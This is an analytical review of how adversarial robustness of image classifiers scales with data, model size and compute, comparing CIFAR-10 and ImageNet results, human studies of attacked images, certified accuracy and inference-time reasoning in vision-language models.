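
Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take $10^{30}$ FLOPs, about 700 million times the compute used for WRN-94-16, their best network. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 or MI300 GPUs. With the rounded parameters, the formula gives 88.7% at $10^{30}$ FLOPs, which is close to the limit, so "matching" here means coming within about two points of the human score.

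The limit lies far outside the data. The law puts the loss of WRN-94-16 at about 0.70, well above 0.48, and no real generator produces perfect images. Approach 1 has no floor, while Approach 3, which fits all seven image sources, has a floor of 0.52, which the same line converts to 86.8%.

The conversion from loss to accuracy is an extrapolation too. The line reaches 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34 and would give 126% at a loss of zero, so the true relationship must flatten somewhere. If it starts to flatten before the loss falls to 0.48, the limit is below 90%.

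A loss can also have a floor above zero even when the classifier makes no mistakes. The WideResNets were trained with label smoothing, which set the target probability for the correct class to 0.91. If the test loss used the same smoothed labels, even a perfect classifier would have a loss of 0.50, slightly above the fitted floor. Bartoldson and colleagues describe the test loss as the TRADES loss with $\beta = 5$, which can be computed with or without smoothing.

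### What people saw in the attacked images

To find out whether the limit was real, Bartoldson and colleagues saved the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled WRN-94-16. Three members of their research group and GPT-4 assigned each one to a CIFAR-10 class and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then did the same for the original images.

On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that both would also have correctly labelled the other 7,371 images, which the network had classified correctly under attack. This gives an estimated accuracy of 90.46% for people and 85.31% for GPT-4.

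An image counted as valid if two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters made the same mistake as the network, such as seeing a dog in what had been a picture of a horse. The others no longer showed a clear object.

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 79.49% |
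| Estimated human accuracy | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Removing the invalid images raises the human and network scores by about six points each, and the gap between them stays at 17 points. Invalid images therefore help explain why people score below 100%, but they don't explain the gap between people and the network.

### Do invalid images cause the limit?

The main evidence that they do is that the law's predicted limit of 89.8% is close to the human accuracy of 90.46%. This may be a coincidence, because other reasonable estimates differ by several points. A classifier that failed only on the 727 invalid images would score 92.7%, and the limit predicted by Approach 3 is 86.8%.

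Some of the human errors were also not caused by the attack. The three people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies they labelled 85% to 89% of the originals correctly, depending on whether the 25% is relative or absolute. They therefore mislabelled 300 to 400 of the originals, which could account for three or four of the 9.5 percentage points by which people fell short of 100%.

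Three raters from one research group are also too few to give a precise figure for people in general. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge this and put some of the images in a public online quiz.

The choice of images adds more uncertainty, because they all came from attacks on one network, and attacks on another would have produced different images. Nobody checked whether people could recognise the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly. The attacks also weren't designed to fool people, and Bartoldson and colleagues note that their figures don't show how people would perform against attacks that were. Such attacks would probably lower the human score.

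A classifier could, in principle, label an invalid image correctly. If an attack makes a horse look like a dog, a network could still learn to output "horse" for every small variation of that photograph. This would cause an error elsewhere only if a real picture of a dog lay just as close. A network that classifies by appearance, as people do, would get the image wrong, but that alone doesn't prove a mathematical limit.

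Some of the floor may come from training on images that the attack has made ambiguous. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that could be either a dog or a horse after the 10-step attack used in training. The network is still trained to label it "horse". If many training images are like this, removing them might lower the floor.

### How ImageNet differs

ImageNet differs from CIFAR-10 in at least four ways that could move the limit.

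| Difference | Likely effect on the limit |
|---|---|
| Budget of 4/255 instead of 8/255 | Raises it |
| Larger images | Probably raises it for people, unclear for networks |
| 1,000 classes, many of them similar | Lowers it |
| Wrong or debatable labels | Lowers it |

A smaller budget leaves the attacker less able to erase an object or draw a new one. Today's networks are much more robust at smaller budgets. Singh, Croce and Hein's ConvNeXt-B with the convolutional stem reached about 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255, but only 33.2% at 8/255, even after they fine-tuned it for the larger budget. Nobody seems to have measured how much the smaller budget helps people recognize attacked images.

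ImageNet's similar classes would probably lower the limit, because making one breed of dog look like another should take a smaller change than making a horse look like a dog. They also make a human study harder to run, because most people can't name many of the classes even in unaltered photographs.

Label errors lower the limit because a network that correctly identifies the object is marked wrong when the label is wrong. They also lower clean accuracy, which robust accuracy can never exceed because the attacker may leave the image unchanged. WRN-94-16 has a clean accuracy of 93.7% on CIFAR-10. AdvXL's two final ImageNet models reach 83.9%, which would have to rise by more than six points for 90% robust accuracy to be possible.

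### Small changes that people notice

Invalid images do occur at ImageNet's resolution. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used ResNet-50 networks to design small changes to ImageNet photographs. They showed each altered photograph for a fifth of a second to online participants, who chose among nine broad categories such as dog, bird and fish.

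With an ℓ2 limit of 30 on the changes to each image, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. For comparison, the ℓ2 distance between two ImageNet photographs is typically about 130. When the change was designed to suggest a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

These effects appeared only when the changes were designed using an adversarially trained network. Changes designed using an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people. The number of invalid images therefore depends on which network is attacked and may grow as networks become more robust.

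The changes were much larger than RobustBench allows. Moving all 150,528 values in a photograph by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 size of

$$\frac{4}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 6.1$$

which is about a fifth of 30. People chose the intended category more than 10% of the time only when the limit reached about 9, which corresponds to moving every value by about 6/255. ImageNet's usual budget is below that level and CIFAR-10's is above it.

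This suggests that invalid images are rarer on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which would make the limit higher. But the comparison is rough, because pushing people towards a chosen category is harder than confusing them, and because Gaziv and colleagues tested only broad categories, which are harder to confuse than ImageNet's narrower ones.

### Why continued gains don't rule out a limit

Wang, Li and colleagues report no sign of saturation in AdvXL's longest scaling run, which reached 68.2% robust accuracy after 5.12 billion images. This could be read as evidence against a limit on ImageNet.

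If the limit on ImageNet were 90%, a network at 68% would still be improving, as the WideResNet law predicts for networks at that level on CIFAR-10. The AdvXL result shows that the limit is at least 68%, and the later ImageNet record raises that lower bound to 71.54%.

Clean accuracy may be the tighter constraint, because it did not rise from ViT-H/14 to the larger ViT-g/14. If clean accuracy had levelled off at 83.9%, robust accuracy could not reach 90%. However, two networks trained on the same data are too few to show that clean accuracy has levelled off.

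### Do more pixels help the attacker?

A larger image gives the attacker more values to change, and many tiny changes can add up. If every value moves by $\varepsilon$ in the most harmful direction, the loss rises by approximately

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

where the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute sensitivity of the loss to each value. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures before training, this sum grows as the square root of the number of values. With 49 times as many values on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, the same $\varepsilon$ would do seven times as much damage. Halving the budget reduces that to 3.5 times.

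The proof covers untrained networks, and training could remove the effect. The same paper notes that higher resolution should intuitively help a classifier, because neighbouring pixels in real photographs are strongly correlated.

Experiments with trained networks mostly support the claim that the attacker has an advantage. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) used ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels, and trained a separate ResNet-18 for each size. The networks became more vulnerable as resolution rose, although the photographs' intrinsic dimension barely changed.

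*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 192 networks and three datasets, with image sizes from 64 to 400 pixels. The researchers measured the smallest change that fooled a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on photographs of seeds, the typical change per value fell from about 4/255 at 64 pixels to 1.7/255 at 400 pixels.

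Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues stopped each attack during adversarial training as soon as it succeeded, so their networks trained on weaker examples than is usual for ImageNet. They also leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of large images or from the networks' design.

Singh, Croce and Hein found the opposite when they enlarged only the test images. They trained networks at 224 pixels and tested them at 192 to 384 pixels with the same ℓ∞ budget. All the networks did best at 256 or 288 pixels. The table shows the results for ConvNeXt-B with the convolutional stem.

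| Test | 224 pixels | 256 pixels | 288 pixels | 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Robust accuracy at 4/255 | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

Most of the gain at 4/255 comes from better clean accuracy. Of the images that the network classified correctly without an attack, it still classified 74% correctly under attack at 224 pixels and between 73% and 75% at the larger sizes. At 8/255, this share fell from 40% at 224 pixels to 36% at 320, so larger images helped the attacker more than they helped the network recognise objects.

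Differences between the experiments may explain the conflict. Singh, Croce and Hein enlarged images by less than a factor of two and kept the network fixed, while the other two studies trained a new network at each size and covered a much wider range of sizes.

None of these experiments measures the limit, because all the networks are far below it. More pixels should help people recognise attacked images. A 32×32 image is hard to recognise even before an attack, and a 224×224 photograph contains much more detail that the attacker would have to hide.

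### Another explanation for the gap with people

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) attribute the gap between networks and people to how many inputs a network accepts as examples of a class. For a class such as "cat", they consider every input that the network gives a "cat" probability above 0.9. They sample from this set by starting with random noise and adjusting it until the probability exceeds 0.9.

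They then estimate the set's dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which its members vary. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is ten.

| | Values per image | Dimension for an ordinary network | Dimension for real photographs of one class |
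|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

An ordinary network therefore classifies a vast range of inputs as cats with high confidence, and most of these inputs look like noise to a person. If the set of "cat" inputs extends in almost every direction, any picture of a dog is probably close to it, and a small perturbation can make the network classify the dog as a cat.

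Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified set shaped like an ellipsoid. If the set has $d$ dimensions in a $D$-dimensional space, the directions it doesn't cover contribute $(D-d)/6$ to the expected squared distance from a random point. For CIFAR-10, their contribution is about 510 when $d$ is 10 but only 2 when $d$ is 3,060.

Their measurements fit the idea. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets that lay further from random points. The most robust networks' sets still had a dimension of about 250, roughly 25 times that of real photographs. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

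This evidence is correlational, and the confidence threshold may account for part of the correlation. On CIFAR-10, robust networks usually give the correct class a probability of 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%. A threshold of 0.9 is therefore much harder for a robust network to meet, which could shrink the set of inputs that meet it for reasons unrelated to attacks. The link from dimension to vulnerability also depends on the ellipsoid model, and no experiment lowered the dimension directly to test whether robustness improved.

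The dimension hypothesis doesn't predict any limit. It attributes the errors to a fault in the networks that better training might correct, rather than to invalid test images. Both explanations could be right about CIFAR-10, since removing the invalid images still left a 17-point gap between WRN-94-16 and people. On ImageNet, nobody has separated the errors that people would also make from those that only networks make, so the 29% of images that the best networks still get wrong can't be used to estimate a limit.

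## Robustness scaling measured in other ways

Few groups have run adversarial training on ImageNet at scale. Three other studies report trends that resemble the WideResNet law, but they measure something else, so they don't fill this gap. The law describes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's parameters and can follow its gradients, whereas a black-box attacker has no such access.

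| | Networks | Changes to the image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet law | Adversarially trained | White-box attack within ℓ∞ 8/255 | Accuracy under attack, an upper bound on robust accuracy |
| Black-box comparison | Ordinary pre-trained classifiers | Visible alterations of any size | Share of correct answers lost |
| Certified accuracy | 1-Lipschitz | Every change within a limit, usually ℓ2 36/255 | Proved lower bound on robust accuracy |
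| Inference compute | Vision–language models | White-box attacks up to 64/255, and images attacked in advance | Attack steps needed, or accuracy |

### Black-box tests of pre-trained networks

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 existing classifiers, with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and 1.2 million to 22 billion training images. It is also the source of the earlier formula for attack success and network size. Its six black-box tests include random colour changes, semi-transparent masks, simulated bad weather and paintings. The attack success rate is the average share of a network's initially correct answers that become wrong after the change.

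The abstract gives the benefit of ten times more data as 3.2% and of a network ten times larger as 13.4%. Both are percentage points, as the fitted line for data shows:

$$\text{attack success rate (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} D$$

Increasing the number of images from 1.2 million to 12 million lowers the predicted rate from 36.3% to 33.2%, a relative fall of only 9%. Increasing the number of parameters from 25.6 million, the size of a ResNet-50, to 256 million lowers it from 42.0% to 28.6%, a relative fall of about a third.

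Because network size and amount of data were correlated (0.59), the researchers also fitted both together. In that fit, ten times more data was associated with a gain of only 0.46 points, and a network ten times larger was associated with a gain of 12.5 points.

The joint fit probably understates the value of data because it mixes collections of very different quality. The most robust network, DINOv2-G, learned from 142 million carefully selected images and slightly outperformed networks trained on about 155 times as many. Comparisons within one type of network show a larger effect. Adding ImageNet-21K to the fine-tuning data of a BEiTv2 transformer lowered its attack success rate from 25.4% to 20.1%. Increasing a CLIP network's training data from 400 million to 2.5 billion images lowered its rate from 27.1% to 24.3%. But another CLIP network of the same size reached 18.5% with 2 billion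 images from different sources, so the choice of images mattered more than the sixfold increase in their number.

These results are weak evidence about gradient attacks within a small budget, because the black-box tests don't search for the most harmful change. Suppose the loss is equally sensitive to all 150,528 values in a photograph. To a first approximation, moving each value up or down by ε at random changes the loss by about $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 1/388, of the change from moving every value by ε in its most harmful direction. A network can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail under a perturbation too small to see.

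Networks trained by matching images with text, such as CLIP, had the lowest average attack success rate in the black-box comparison, at 27.9%, compared with 34.3% for networks trained on class labels. But gradient attacks easily defeat an ordinary CLIP encoder. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, a chatbot that uses one scored 121 for its captions of unaltered photographs and 13 under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255. With an adversarially fine-tuned encoder, it scored 107 on unaltered photographs and 61 under attack.

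The researchers also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for three epochs with geometric masks on half the images. Under the harshest mask, its accuracy on ten easy ImageNet classes rose from 26% to 87%, about the same as a DINOv2 network with more than three times as many parameters. The improvement didn't extend to masks in colours it hadn't seen in training. Training against a particular change can therefore outweigh a large difference in size. None of the 36 networks in the scaling fit had such training, whereas every network used to fit the WideResNet law did.

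The study supports the law's general claim that larger networks and more data help, but for a different kind of robustness. It found that data had a weak effect, which doesn't contradict the law's nearly equal exponents for data and network size, because the study didn't vary both under one training method. It doesn't test the law's split of training compute or its loss floor. The study lists gradient-based attacks as future work.

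### Certified accuracy

A certificate proves that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the network's answer, whereas a failed attack does not. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) used 1-Lipschitz networks to study how certified accuracy depends on training data.

A function $g$ is 1-Lipschitz if its output never moves further than its input:

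$$\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2 \le \|x-x'\|_2$$

If every layer has this property, so does the whole network. Suppose the network's score for the correct class exceeds the next-highest score by $M$. An input change of ℓ2 size $\varepsilon$ can reduce this lead by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$, so it cannot alter the prediction if $M > \sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$. At the usual limit of $\varepsilon = 36/255$, a lead of 0.2 is enough, and checking it takes one forward pass.

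A large lead does not guarantee robustness without the Lipschitz property. In *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary ResNet-56 had a lead of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but that lead disappeared within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24 for the same image.

The usual certified limit, an ℓ2 size of 36/255, is much smaller than the budget in the WideResNet law. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of 1.74, about 12 times that limit. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) reports 41.8% certified accuracy at the law's budget, while WRN-94-16 scored 73.7% under AutoAttack. Part of that gap may arise because certification can fail on images where the network is robust.

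#### Data, compute and model size

Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and lengthened training on the smaller subsets to keep compute constant. Each doubling of the number of images added about five percentage points of certified accuracy. When they kept the dataset fixed and trained for longer, accuracy improved less and less.

Prach and Lampert's experiment separates the number of different images from the total number seen, which the runs behind the WideResNet law did not do. Its results suggest that most of the gain from more data comes from the variety of images. This agrees with the diminishing gains from repeated passes over ImageNet-1K.

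They offer an intuition for the steady gain per doubling. If a network's answer on a test image depends mainly on the most similar training image, then the chance that the $n$th training image is more similar than all earlier ones is $1/n$, and these chances add up to roughly the logarithm of $n$. The gain per doubling can't stay constant all the way to 100%, though, and their results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 follow an S-shaped curve. The WideResNet law uses a power law above a floor, but the two shapes can look much alike over the middle of the range.

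The gain also shrinks when a network of fixed size trains on large synthetic datasets. In Altstidl and colleagues' longest runs with the LOT-L network, certified accuracy was 64.4% without synthetic images, 68.9% with one million and 69.0% with ten million. The two runs with synthetic images each used about 21 million of them, counting repeats, so the larger dataset added variety but not more training. Prach and Lampert also found diminishing gains from synthetic images when they didn't enlarge the network.

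They showed that their networks had enough capacity for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, though they did not vary model size systematically. Even at an ℓ2 perturbation limit of 1, a simple fully connected network had almost perfect certified accuracy on them, but it did much worse on test images. They expect larger networks to help once there is far more data.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) measures how model size affects certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Without synthetic images, increasing the model from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy from 71.2% to 73.2% at a perturbation limit of 36/255 but lowered it from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255. With synthetic images, increasing it from 256 million to 512 million raised accuracy at both limits, from 79.2% to 81.7% and from 54.9% to 55.8%. The effect of model size therefore depends on the training data, as it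 did for AdvXL's transformers on ImageNet, whereas the WideResNet formula adds the effects of size and data separately.

On 400 ImageNet classes, with an ℓ2 limit of 1, Hu and colleagues widened a 32-layer network in four steps that each roughly doubled its parameters.

| Width | 1,024 | 1,456 | 2,048 | 2,896 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 22.9% | 24.5% | 26.2% | 28.2% | 30.0% |

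Each step added 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of slowing. Deepening a network of width 2,048 helped less, and certified accuracy stopped rising at about 64 layers. The apparent scaling therefore depends on how the network is enlarged here too.

#### Why robustness might need so much data

Prach and Lampert prove that a robust classifier can exist but be almost impossible to learn. In their example, each input has many large coordinates that determine the label through an arbitrary rule, plus one tiny coordinate whose sign gives the label. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny coordinate and make no mistakes. But an attacker can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary rule, and the number of examples needed for that grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

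CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this problem. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving only 2% of the variation. An ordinary network still classified 85% of test images correctly, but a 1-Lipschitz network reached only 9% certified accuracy. This is a reason to expect a large data term in any robustness law, though it doesn't determine the exponent.

The theorem assumes that a perfectly robust classifier exists, while the WideResNet law predicts a limit of about 90%. Both can be right because the limit depends on the perturbation budget. A change of 36/255 in ℓ2 is unlikely to turn a picture of a horse into a dog, but some changes within the law's much larger budget would.

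#### What certified results say about architecture

After long training, Prach and Lampert's convolutional and fully connected networks had very similar certified accuracy at each dataset size. This is some evidence that the benefit of more data carries over to other architectures. Transformers are harder to test because standard self-attention is not Lipschitz, meaning that no fixed number limits how much it can amplify a change in its input. This is because the attention weights themselves depend on the input. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at limits comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt uses parts of transformer design but replaces attention with shifts of features between neighbouring positions.

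### Spending compute at inference

The WideResNet law covers only training compute, and each trained network classifies an image in one forward pass. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) studied whether extra compute at inference can also add robustness. The team includes Bartoldson and Kailkhura from the WideResNet study. In earlier tests on OpenAI's o1, more reasoning lowered the success rate of image attacks only from 46% to 39%. McDonald and colleagues proposed that inference compute helps more when a model's training data resemble the attacked images.

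The six models tested were vision–language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. Three were versions of LLaVA-v1.5 with different amounts of adversarial training. The original had none, FARE's image encoder was fine-tuned against attacks of 2/255, and Delta2 was adversarially trained at 8/255 throughout.

#### White-box attacks

In one experiment, the model had to name a property of an object, such as the shape of a football, while PGD altered the image to make the model answer "cube". The prompt could include a sentence saying that the ball is round, with an instruction to trust the text over the image. Repeating that sentence used more inference compute. The table gives the number of PGD steps the attacker needed, averaged over 12 combinations of image and property.

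| Model and budget | No sentence | Once | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| FARE, 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| LLaVA, 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE, 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2, 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

At 16/255, no attack on Delta2 succeeded within 100 steps. McDonald and colleagues conclude that inference compute helps robust models most. But the first added sentence also contains the right answer, and adding it accounts for most of Delta2's gain. The further gain from repetition, which adds compute but no information, is 12 steps, and each average has a standard error of 8 to 10 steps.

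A model that takes more attack steps to fool doesn't necessarily have higher robust accuracy, since a change that fools it may still exist within the budget. The budget of 64/255 is also eight times the one in the WideResNet law, and successful attacks on Delta2 made the ball visibly cube-shaped.

#### Reasoning about attacked images

A second experiment used Attack-Bard, 200 images that other researchers had attacked at 16/255 using different models. McDonald and colleagues compared direct answers with answers that followed a written description of the image, a form of chain-of-thought reasoning. The LLaVA models chose from 30 labels and the two larger models from 1,000.

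| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

On attacked images, only the gains for FARE and Delta2 were statistically significant in the study's test. However, FARE gained just three percentage points more than LLaVA, a difference of six images. Reasoning also helped on clean images, and the ratio of attacked to clean accuracy hardly changed, going from 55% to 54% for LLaVA and from 91% to 92% for FARE. For Delta2, the attacked images were no harder than the clean ones to begin with. In this test, reasoning seems to have improved recognition in general, and the robust models kept that benefit under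 attack.

The sixth model, InternVL 3.5, was trained to reason at length. Giving it thousands of tokens to reason about each image significantly raised its accuracy on attacked images only after McDonald and colleagues had adversarially fine-tuned its image encoder. But the version fine-tuned at 4/255 gained less from extra reasoning than versions fine-tuned at larger budgets, even though it started with higher accuracy on attacked images. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already produced most of the available gain.

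These experiments don't vary training compute systematically, so they neither support nor contradict the law's exponents, image-quality terms or floor. They suggest that inference compute can't replace adversarial training. Adding inference compute to the law would require measuring robust accuracy for networks of several sizes, each with several amounts of inference compute, under attacks that target the reasoning as well as the final answer.
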